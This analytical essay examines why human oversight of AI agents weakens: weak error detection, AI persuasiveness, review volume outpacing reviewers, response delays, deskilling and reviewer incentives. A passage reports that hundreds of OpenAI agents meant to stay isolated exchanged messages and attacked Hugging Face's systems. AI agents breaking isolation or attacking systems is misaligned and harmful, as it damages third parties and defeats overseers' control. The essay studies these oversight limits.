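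Participants who saw only the answer judged correctly 53.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their figures imply that they rejected about 47% of the wrong answers, but also 39% of the right ones. A checker who rejects half of all answers at random has a detection rate (d) of 0.5 and provides no information. Detection rates therefore mean little without the rate of false alarms, which the sampling formula leaves out.

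People who know the subject do better, but they still miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in the output of an AI system that rates videos of teaching, then asked experts to verify the output. The experts caught 44% of the errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct output. An auditor who did equally well on the 150 invoices would catch at least one faulty invoice in about 73% of samples, but would also flag about 15 good invoices for every one or two bad ones. An auditor who understands invoices can investigate every flagged invoice and clear the good ones, but one who understands less than the worker may have to ask the worker which alarms are real.

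A checker who doesn't understand the work can instead trust workers who have been right before. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how well people learn to do this in four preregistered experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, which an earlier group had answered correctly only 47% of the time. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, which argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

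When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the always-right assistant 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%. Trust mostly started high and fell only when participants saw evidence that the assistant was wrong.

Feedback like this is easy to get for some kinds of work and nearly impossible to get for others. A supplier will complain within weeks if an agent pays the wrong account, but the factory may not find out that the agent misapplied a tax rule until a tax inspection years later. A good record also doesn't protect anyone against the next wrong answer. In the first experiment, assistants that had been right four times in a row were still significantly more persuasive than chance when they argued for something false, although only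 24 participants were in that position.

### The worker's own explanation

A checker who can't follow the work will naturally ask the worker to explain it, and there is some evidence that this helps. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. They avoided its mistakes 27.5% of the time when they saw only its answer, and 47.5% of the time when they also saw its explanation. With the explanation, they also agreed with its correct answers more often (89.2% against 62.5%).

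Palod and colleagues found less benefit. An explanation arguing that the answer was right raised acceptance of right answers from 61% to 75%, but it also seems to have raised acceptance of wrong answers, from about 53% to 58%. With groups of 25 people, the second increase is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the explanation helped people catch errors. Showing people arguments both for and against the answer worked better, cutting acceptance of wrong answers to about 47%, though overall accuracy was still only 60.4%.

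The two results are compatible if explanations help mainly when people can check the steps. Everything needed to assess an LSAT argument is usually on the page, so a bad explanation can reveal the error. Readers of a physics derivation have to take many more steps on trust. This is only a guess, because the studies used different people and AI systems.

Explanations can also mislead people about subjects they understand well. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of answers to commonsense questions and found that AI-written arguments changed which answers people considered plausible, sometimes in favor of implausible ones. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people who evaluated AI answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. An AI agent can easily write a long, formal answer with many citations, whether or not the work is sound.

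*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments. In one, members of the public discussed British policy questions by text with either an AI system or a skilled human. The AI moved their opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had helped choose the topics, spent about eight hours preparing and earned more if they did well.

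The AI's advantage seems to have come from quantity. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human speed and message length, it no longer outperformed the debaters, who had received extra coaching by then. The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Participants were also very bad at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with their feeling that the other side had lied or made things up.

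A reviewer who relies on the agent's account of its work could easily end up in the same position, reading a long, fluent list of claims and unable to tell which are wrong. The US bank supervisors' warning against simply taking a model developer's word applies here too.

But these results don't show that AI agents can talk reviewers into approving bad work. Most of the conversations were about policy, where a change of opinion isn't necessarily a mistake, and nobody asked the participants to look for errors or gave them records to check. Someone reviewing an invoice can ask for the delivery note and refuse to sign until it arrives. The AI was also told to persuade, which an agent explaining an invoice normally wouldn't be, although training on approval could teach it to do the same. The effect fell from 12.9 points immediately afterwards to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but that is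 less reassuring for a payment, because the money has gone by the time the manager reconsiders.

### How large the gap is now

In some kinds of mathematics, AI systems are already ahead of almost any checker a company could hire. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard problems compiled by the research institute Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September 2026, according to the technology outlet QbitAI in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. The problems have known answers, so scoring them doesn't require anyone to understand the solutions. If a company asked the same system for an argument with no answer key, it would need someone who could follow the argument well enough to check it.

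The evidence from open-ended research points the other way. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage and access to powerful computers. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' results as they would a conference submission.

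The reviewers rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including debugging the computers and running hundreds of experiments, but their research judgment was poor. They gave up on promising ideas after small, weak tests and then presented the failures as findings. One reviewer objected that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after a few had failed. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way. On this kind of work, the checkers understood more than the worker.

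They were also exceptionally well prepared because they had spent months on the same question. Reviewers may lose that advantage if agents take over the work. Even so, grading took days, and Kirgis and colleagues had to ask the agents to rewrite their first drafts because the writing was too hard to understand. Ordinary reviewers are much less reliable. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Some of those reviewers might have accepted the agents' papers.

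Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with newer models. Before running the exercise, they also asked twelve collaborators to predict how the agents would do. Nine of the eleven who answered the question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. Such predictions matter for oversight because a checker who misjudges where the worker is weak will spend time checking the wrong things.

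OpenAI's staff still intervene often in their agents' work. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the previous six months, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. So people could usually still follow the work well enough to redirect it. But OpenAI identified these cases with its own automated classifier, and an intervention might be anything from correcting a serious mistake to clarifying a request. The figure also counts only the times someone stepped in. If it falls over the next year, the agents may need less help, or the researchers may no longer notice when the agents need it.

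## What happens when agents produce and act faster than people can follow

A reviewer who understands an agent's work perfectly can still fail as a control if there is too much work to examine or if most of the harm happens before the review. Most of the evidence on volume comes from software development, where companies adopted AI agents early and tools record who looked at what.

### Review at a company that doubled its output

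Programmers usually propose a change to a shared codebase by opening a *pull request*, which a colleague can read, comment on and approve before anyone merges the change. This approval is the same control as the factory manager's signature on an invoice, except that the software logs every step.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows an unnamed company through a rapid rise in output. The company sells software to other businesses and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months, and the company paid for unlimited use of AI tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company was labeling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

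To separate the effect of AI on output from everything else that changed at the company, He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. The comparison is fair only if the developers who started using AI would otherwise have followed the same trend as their colleagues. The output of those developers was flat before they started, which supports the assumption, but they chose when to start rather than being assigned at random.

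The preferred estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. Two stricter methods gave smaller average effects, neither significant at the 5% level. The raw increase was larger, from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests per active developer per month.

The review figures are weaker evidence about causes because they only compare one company at two points in time, but they still help show what happens when reviewers have more to check. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61.

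Over this period, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while *silent approvals*, in which a person approves without writing anything, stayed at about half. AI reviewers examined about 19% of pull requests at the start of the period and about 84% at the end.

These percentages understate the change because the total was growing. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 later.

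| What human reviewers did | Per 100 pull requests at the start | Per 310 later |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote at least one comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 |

The middle row is what remains after subtracting the other two. The calculation assumes that the review percentages start from the same months as the volume figures, January to April 2025. On that assumption, the number of changes no person reviewed rose ninefold.

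Together, the reviewers commented on about two-thirds more changes than before. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. It looks as if each person had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention to give, and the extra changes got a quick look or none. But a comment is an imperfect sign of attention, since a reviewer can read a change closely and find nothing to say.

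Suppose 2% of changes are faulty and a human reviewer recognizes half of the faults in the changes they examine. At the start, 100 changes contain 2 faults, of which reviewers catch 0.9 and miss 1.1. Later, 310 changes contain 6.2 faults, of which reviewers catch 2.1 and miss 4.1. Reviewers would still have missed 3.4 faults if the company had kept reviewing 89% of changes, and 3.1 if they had examined every change. Most of the increase in missed faults therefore comes from the higher volume, and a company that triples its output needs better review or fewer faults per change to keep the number of missed faults from rising.

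This example leaves out the AI reviewers. How much protection the company actually lost depends on how many faults those reviewers catch, which He and colleagues did not measure.

The shortage of attention affected everything in the queue, and people did not seem to neglect AI-authored work in particular. After adjusting for size, AI-authored pull requests were about as likely to get a human review as other pull requests by the same author in the same month, though they took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge.

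Careful review also stayed slow. Among pull requests that received a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the surge, 114 hours at the peak and about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered mainly because fewer pull requests received human comments. Late in the period, the company began using AI review and automatic approval for some pull requests instead of human review.

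He and colleagues consider this company close to a best case for gains in output because it had unlimited AI budgets and many new codebases. For the same reason, it may have reached the limits of human review sooner than most. A company that adopts AI more slowly might have time to train more reviewers.

### Whether the unreviewed changes did any harm

The share of pull requests that were *reverts*, meaning changes that undo an earlier change, fell slightly across the company. It should have risen if weaker review was letting more bad code through. Reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, but pull requests of all kinds per developer rose 1.8-fold. Developers opened more bug fixes in the week or two after an AI-authored change, but new features increased by about the same amount, so bug fixes did not rise disproportionately.

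By the end, nearly a third of changes were going in without human review. If many of them had failed in ways that users noticed, engineers would probably have reverted more of them than they did, which is evidence that the company was not filling its product with obviously broken code.

Reverts are much weaker evidence about faults that are hard to notice. Before an engineer can revert a change, someone has to see that something is wrong, trace it to that change and decide to undo the change rather than patch it. A security hole that nobody has exploited yet doesn't lead to a revert, and neither does code that works today but that nobody will be able to modify next year. The reviewers were best placed to notice such problems, but they were short of time. AI use also rose most steeply in the last few months of the data, which left little time for slow problems to appear.

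Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests in general, which is mild evidence to the contrary. He and colleagues had no access to the company's bug reports, so they could not tell whether developers were clearing old defects or repairing new ones. AI tools also write more regular titles, which may have made bug fixes easier to identify.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) looked for defects more directly. It compared how often 2,275 merged pull requests by agents and the same number by people introduced bugs in popular open-source Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely to introduce bugs as the human ones, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

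That is reassuring about the work the agents were doing, but most of it was easy. Developers mainly used agents for repetitive, well-structured jobs such as documentation, tests and dependency updates. The comparison also includes only changes that somebody had agreed to merge, so it doesn't show how good the agents' work would have been without that filter. And bugs, like reverts, appear in the data only after someone has noticed a problem.

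### Review rates in open-source projects

Open-source projects publish their code and reviews, so researchers can study thousands of them at once. Researchers have not seen the same general collapse in coverage in these projects.

Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 codebases from 224 organizations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. People reviewed about 80% of merged pull requests in both periods where no AI use was detected. The rate was typically lower where AI use was detected, by a median of 8.1 percentage points.

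But weighting each codebase by its number of regular contributors removes the gap. The 8.1-point figure counts every pull request equally, so a project that merges thousands of AI-written changes with little review has a large effect on the average. In June 2026, people reviewed 71% of AI pull requests and 79% of others when each counted equally, but 78% of both after weighting. The typical contributor therefore works on a project that reviews AI-written code about as often as other code. The lower unweighted rate comes from a smaller number of projects that merge a lot of AI-written code.

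A similar pattern appears among individual accounts. Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 "fleet operators", accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. These accounts produced less than 5% of merged pull requests in early 2024 and about 15% by the second quarter of 2026. People reviewed about half of their changes at the beginning and only 20% in June 2026. But among projects that were active throughout, the rate that month was 44%, so most of the drop came from other projects. The definition depends only on volume, and some of these accounts may run older kinds of automation, but a large producer gets less scrutiny per change even if it is not very intelligent.

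Coverage is also a poor measure of how closely anyone looked. In early 2024, reviewers wrote 4.0 comments per thousand lines in the changes they reviewed. By June 2026, they wrote 1.8 in changes where Bodkin and colleagues detected no AI and 1.4 in changes where AI was detected. The study's monthly figures, excluding the fleet operators, imply that reviewers wrote about twice as many comments as before on nearly five times as many lines. Part of this drop in comments per line may be harmless, because the line counts include tool-generated files that nobody needs to read. Still, He and colleagues found a similar pattern at the company they studied, where reviewers wrote more in total but their comments covered a smaller share of the work.

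Much of the apparent contradiction among other studies of agent pull requests comes from differences in which projects they compare and whom they count as a reviewer.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61% of agent pull requests in fairly popular projects had no recorded review. In projects that also had comparable human pull requests, 29% of the agents' changes went without review, compared with 35% of the human ones. Many of the reviews came from AI tools, and a person took part in reviewing only about 30% of the agents' changes and 31% of the human ones. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing test, which don't show that anyone had evaluated the change.

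*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) separated pull requests that an agent submitted under its own account from those that a person submitted with an agent's help. When a person submitted with an agent's help, 79% of the merged pull requests had no comment or review from anyone else, compared with 20% when people worked without AI. When the agent submitted the pull request itself, only about 1% got no human response.

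One possible explanation for this apparent paradox is that a developer who has used an agent may feel that one person has already checked the code, and so merge it without asking anyone else. If the agent opens the pull request under its own name, nobody has checked the code yet, so someone has to review it.

It is debatable whether the developer's own review should count as a check. The developer may have read and understood every line, but they also asked for the change and want it merged. US bank supervisors warned about this kind of conflict among people who use models.

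In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that agents' work gets more independent review than human work if the developer who invoked the agent counts as an independent reviewer, and less if that developer doesn't. In their data, that developer was the only person to examine 40% of agent pull requests, while the author was the only person to examine 21.5% of human ones.

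Agarwal and colleagues also provide the best evidence that review can recover. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent pull requests in their sample had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the human level of about 14%. People seem to have merged agents' work rather carelessly when it was new, then begun treating it like anyone else's. The measure appears to include reviews by the developer who invoked the agent, so it is weaker evidence about independent checking. Agarwal and colleagues also note that Yu and co-authors found the reverse when they followed individual reviewers, who approved more and commented less over time.

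A growing volume of AI work does not automatically drive out human review. Open-source maintainers can reject a change or leave it waiting for months, and they have no target for merged pull requests. Open-source projects may also be at an earlier stage of AI adoption. By the second quarter of 2026, Bodkin and colleagues could trace AI use in about 17% of pull requests, which is a minimum, compared with about 90% at the company He and colleagues studied.

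### The cost of examining each action

Some AI safety researchers argue that human oversight of AI systems will usually fail because the systems take too many actions. People could judge almost any single action if they spent long enough on it, but nobody has time to do that for every action. These researchers expect this problem to arise before AI systems' actions become too subtle for any human to understand, which is where work on *scalable oversight* (methods meant to let weaker supervisors judge the work of stronger AI systems) often starts.

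An organization that relies on human review in effect limits how long it can spend checking each action. Suppose a company merges 2,000 changes a month and its reviewers have 1,000 hours, or half an hour per change. If the number of changes grows 3.1-fold and the reviewers' hours grow 1.5-fold, as at the company He and colleagues studied, the time per change falls to about 15 minutes. Even with half an hour per change, reviewers would miss a fault that takes four hours to find, however clever they were. But the company could easily have someone spend four hours, or even four weeks, on a particular change it suspected.

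A detection rate therefore depends on the reviewer's time as well as their knowledge, and the rate at 15 minutes is the one that matters for control. The short time limits in the experiment by Wen and colleagues make it a poor test of what people can understand, but they are fairly close to the time a busy reviewer gets.

The company could instead use its 1,500 review hours a month to examine 375 of the 6,200 changes for four hours each and let the rest through. If the agent makes the same four-hour fault in 1% of its changes, the sample has about a 98% chance of including at least one, and the company can then look for the others. But if only one of the 6,200 changes has such a fault, the chance of catching it is 6%. Deep sampling is therefore a good way to discover repeated faults, but to stop a single disastrous one, the company has to know in advance which changes are dangerous.

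The worker can also reduce the effort each review takes. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners with code-review experience in 31 countries. Respondents generally did not reject AI-authored pull requests on principle, but their willingness to review one depended on whether it had a limited scope, a clear reason, evidence of testing and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility afterwards. When these are missing, the reviewer has to work them out, so the agent saves the author time by shifting work to the reviewer.

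There is some evidence that agents' work takes more effort to review, even before accounting for its greater volume. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis by Zhong and co-authors of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no increase in rounds, but AI-authored changes drew about 9% more human comments and waited longer. AI has greatly reduced the effort of writing code but has not reduced the effort of human review to the same degree.

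The argument about cost has a limit, because some actions could be so subtle that an organization would not understand them even if it spent its whole budget on them. In those cases, it makes no practical difference whether the problem is cost or comprehension. Most work is probably not like that at present. The experts who graded two AI-written research papers for Kirgis and colleagues found the flaws, but grading took days. A company that produced fifty such papers a week would not have enough graders to check them all, even though people could in principle understand them.

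### How a delay becomes a loss

Everything so far concerns review that happens before a change takes effect. Many agents act first, and people find out afterwards. In that case the damage is roughly

L ≈ r × t

where r is the rate at which the worker does harm and t is the time until someone has noticed it, worked out what to do and stopped it.

For human workers, r is usually low. The factory's clerk makes 12,000 payments a year, or 48 per working day. If the clerk starts using the wrong exchange rate one morning and the manager notices that evening, the factory has 48 payments to correct. An agent that can release 200 payments a minute could make 2,000 wrong payments while the manager is away for ten minutes. To limit the error to 48 payments, the manager would have to stop the agent within about 14 seconds.

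Organizations have been able to tolerate slow detection because people steal slowly. The typical fraud in ACFE's survey cost about $9,000 a month. A control that takes a year to work against a person may be useless against an agent that can do the same things in an hour.

The formula is only approximate. Harm may stop on its own, for example when an account is empty, or it may speed up. Even a few seconds' delay is too long if a single action, such as deleting the only copy of a database, does all the damage. Whether the harm can be undone also varies, since a bank may be able to recall a wrong payment but nobody can recall a published secret.

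A company can close the response-time gap by making the agent wait for approval before each action, but then it has a volume gap again. If a manager spends two minutes on each payment, approving a year's 12,000 payments takes 400 hours, however fast the agent prepares them. Code review is a form of approval in advance, and when the review queue grew, the company in He and colleagues' study let more changes skip review. Other companies with fast agents will probably feel the same pressure, because the daily waiting is easier to see than the accidents it prevents.

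Some AI developers already supervise much of their agents' work by exception. Bodkin and colleagues cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, who has described stages of AI adoption and placed Anthropic at the third. At that stage, agents do the development work, automatic reviews act as guardrails and people step in only when something needs their attention. At the fourth, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once, and other agents start most of them. Supervising by exception saves people a lot of time, but a problem that nothing flags can go unnoticed indefinitely.

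### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Stock markets faced this problem before AI agents existed, because ordinary trading software was already much faster than the people in charge of it. On August 1, 2012, the brokerage firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC explained how in its 2013 order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

In the days before, a Knight technician had installed new code on the servers that sent the firm's orders to the market, but had missed one of the eight. That server still contained an old function that Knight no longer used. When the market opened at 9:30, incoming orders triggered it. While handling 212 customer orders, the system sent millions of orders and completed more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of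 other shares it did not own.

Knight had several chances to prevent or shorten this. No second technician checked the installation, and the firm had no written procedure requiring such a check. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not generally read them. Once trading started, staff had to find the cause while the losses mounted. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which set off the old function there too.

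The loss came to roughly $10 million a minute. Much of the delay came after people knew something was wrong but did not yet understand what it was, so a comprehension gap can lengthen the response time even when somebody notices a problem at once. Speed and volume can defeat human checkers even when the software is no more capable than they are. Knight's engineers were dealing with obsolete code that had been switched on by an honest mistake and did the wrong thing very quickly.

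In 2010 the SEC had already adopted a rule against this kind of accident. The market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers that trade directly on an exchange to have controls that block an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed preset credit or capital limits, if its price or size is out of bounds, or if it looks like a duplicate. The broker must also review regularly whether the controls work, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

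Under this rule, people exercise their judgment in advance. A risk manager can spend a week deciding how much exposure the firm can bear, and the software then applies that limit to each order in a fraction of a second. Nobody has to understand the order or even know about it. People review the orders afterwards, when there is time.

The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule, and Knight paid $12 million to settle the case. Knight's main tool for monitoring risk relied on people watching a screen and produced no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure. Knight had a limit on the account where the unwanted positions piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that would block further orders.

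A working limit would have greatly reduced Knight's loss. Knight built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions in 45 minutes, an average of nearly $150 million a minute. At that rate, if the software had stopped sending orders once those positions reached $100 million, it would have stopped after about 40 seconds. If the loss had stayed in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost about $7 million, which it could have survived.

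Trading suits this approach unusually well because a single number, the money at risk, captures most of what can go wrong. The factory could likewise limit how much its agent pays out per hour. An equivalent limit is harder to define for an agent that edits code or writes to customers, because one bad message can do a lot of damage even if the agent sends very few.

### How long people took to notice two agent incidents

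Two incidents in 2026 give some idea of the delays when AI agents do something their developer did not intend.

The better documented one concerns Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents attacked its systems from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI found on July 20, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably carried it out, and then moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

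The scale helps explain why such agents are hard to follow. An investigation published on August 26 by METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. A person who spent 30 seconds on each message or file would need almost 600 hours, or about 15 working weeks, to get through them all, whereas the attack lasted three days.

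The delays were longer in a June 18 incident involving the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about it in August, at least six weeks later, and the Australian government received a report on September 10, 84 days after the incident.

Neither delay is a direct measure of the harm done. The attack on Hugging Face was over before anyone at OpenAI connected it to the company's agents, so a faster answer on July 14 would not have undone it, but it would have shortened the time in which the same agents could have done something else. An organization can contain an agent before understanding what it did, provided it knows which agent to stop.

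The Medicare dates include two delays with different causes. The first was the time until OpenAI knew about the incident, which better monitoring could have shortened. The second was the time from then until the government had a report, which was between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August OpenAI found out. Monitoring would not have shortened this second delay. The owner of an affected system can't check for damage from an incident it hasn't been told about.

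## How reviewers lose skill and attention when they stop doing the work

A worker can become more capable than its checker without improving, because the checker can get worse. A checker who no longer does the work may forget how to judge it, or may keep the skill but stop looking closely. For example, a factory could install an AI agent that never improves and find five years later that nobody on its staff can check the agent's invoices properly.

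### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where engineers had automated most of the control and left a human operator to watch the system and take over if something went wrong. Bainbridge pointed out that a company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to monitor whether it is doing the job well.

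If a computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, the operator can't check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company brought in the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, it is unclear why human judgment should determine which decisions to accept.

Operators who only monitor a process get worse at running it. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and leaves the output swinging around the target. These skills fade without use, so someone who has spent years monitoring may have become inexperienced again. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people remember best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. The operator then has to take over when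 something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

The loss of skill may go unnoticed for a long time. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The manager who checks the agent's invoices today probably used to prepare invoices by hand, but the manager the factory hires in ten years probably won't have. The factory's controls could weaken as people retire, even if the agent and the written procedures stay the same.

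Bainbridge did not measure how quickly this happens, and an operator's sense of timing may fade faster than an accountant's knowledge of tax rules. More recent studies have measured AI's effect on skill directly, though over short periods.

### Measured effects on skill

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers learning Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio, and half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz about Trio without AI.

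The programmers with the assistant scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27 and were not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which are probably the closest to a reviewer's job. Shen and Tamkin think the group without the assistant learned more because they ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own.

How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Seven programmers asked it only conceptual questions and scored 65% on average. Four left all the coding to it and averaged 39%. Another four repeatedly asked it to debug or verify their code, and they averaged 24% and took the longest. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the weaker programmers may simply have relied on the assistant more. Still, the results give a company slight reason for concern if its reviewers ask an AI system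 what is wrong with each change.

The experiment took about an hour, so it can't show whether someone who has known a subject for ten years forgets it, or whether the AI users would have caught up with more practice. The assistant was a chatbot running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when they use agents, because working out what to ask a chatbot requires some thought about the task.

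The best-known evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025) covers four Polish centers that introduced AI for detecting growths at the end of 2021. It includes only colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, in the three months before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after.

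If adenomas were equally common in both periods, the doctors' detection rate fell by about a fifth. But the study was observational and had no comparison group of centers that never adopted AI, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. Three months is also too short to show whether the loss grows, levels off or disappears with practice. And the doctors may have lost attention rather than skill, since someone used to a computer highlighting growths may search less actively when it is switched off.

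### The cost of looking for rare errors

Attention can fail even when a reviewer's skill is intact. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Some plants tried to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and clicking "approve" probably takes even less thought.

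Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue instead that reviewers stop looking because it isn't worth their effort. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Wharton's summary of their research, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable. Yin, Su and Li (2026) generalized the result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

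In the model, the employer can't see how hard the reviewer works, only whether the final answer is right. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability p and a reviewer who looks carefully catches an error with probability d, the detection rate. If the reviewer approves without looking, the final answer is right with probability 1 − p. If the reviewer looks, it is right with probability 1 − p·(1 − d). Looking therefore raises the chance of a right answer by only p·d. If looking costs the reviewer c in effort and the employer pays a bonus B for each right answer, the reviewer will look only if

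B·p·d ≥ c, or B ≥ c/(p·d)

Suppose checking an invoice takes $2 worth of the factory manager's effort, a check catches half of the errors, and each error that gets through costs the factory $1,000.

| Agent's error rate | What a check is worth to the factory | Bonus needed per correct invoice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50 | $40 |
| 1% | $5 | $400 |
| 0.1% | $0.50 | $4,000 |

At an error rate of 10%, the factory pays the manager an average of $38 per invoice, since 95% of invoices end up correct, and gains $50 from the check. At 1%, the check is still worth more than the effort it takes, but the factory would have to pay nearly $400 per invoice to be sure the manager does it. Almost all of that money would be for invoices the agent got right without help. At 0.1%, the check is worth less than the $2 of effort, so the factory would do better to stop asking for it, unless an error could cost far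 more than $1,000.

Inspecting a random tenth of the invoices and paying bonuses only for those doesn't reduce the cost, because each bonus must be ten times as large. Yin and colleagues prove that as errors become rarer, the necessary pay grows without limit under any rule that rewards only the accuracy of the final answers, including rules based on averages or on agreement with other reviewers. But it could grow much more slowly under these more complicated rules. For a reviewer who doesn't mind risk, the minimum pay they derive only triples as the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, while the simple bonus grows a hundredfold.

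The paradox also depends on the employer seeing only the final answer. If the factory keeps the agent's original invoice, it can tell when the manager has corrected something and pay for the correction. At an error rate of 0.1%, the factory would have to pay the manager $4,000 per correction. But a manager who checked everything would make only about one correction per 2,000 invoices, so the average cost would be $2 per invoice. Such a rare reward probably would not hold anyone's attention, though.

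Professional pride and fear of blame also motivate people to check work, but this version of the model leaves them out. Wharton says professional norms alone are not enough when AI rarely fails, but Yin and colleagues modeled reviewers rather than observing them.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people made less effort when they saw confident AI predictions. The best policy in its analysis was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones. Wharton recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look. If the factory's agent is reliable on domestic invoices and often wrong about import taxes, the manager can concentrate on the imports. But nobody would then be looking for the errors the agent makes confidently.

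### What reviewers approve

Software reviewers often let changes through with little comment. In the open-source projects that Bodkin and colleagues examined, people commented on specific lines of code in 20–26% of merged pull requests from ordinary accounts, and in 3–7% of those from accounts that merged hundreds per quarter. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about half of all pull requests received a silent approval.

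These figures cover only merged changes, so they can't be used to work out how often reviewers approve or refuse work. Even a high approval rate would be weak evidence that reviewers are checking carefully. If an agent is right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of its work, and a reviewer who never looks approves 100%. To tell them apart, the company has to know whether the reviewer approved the incorrect 1%.

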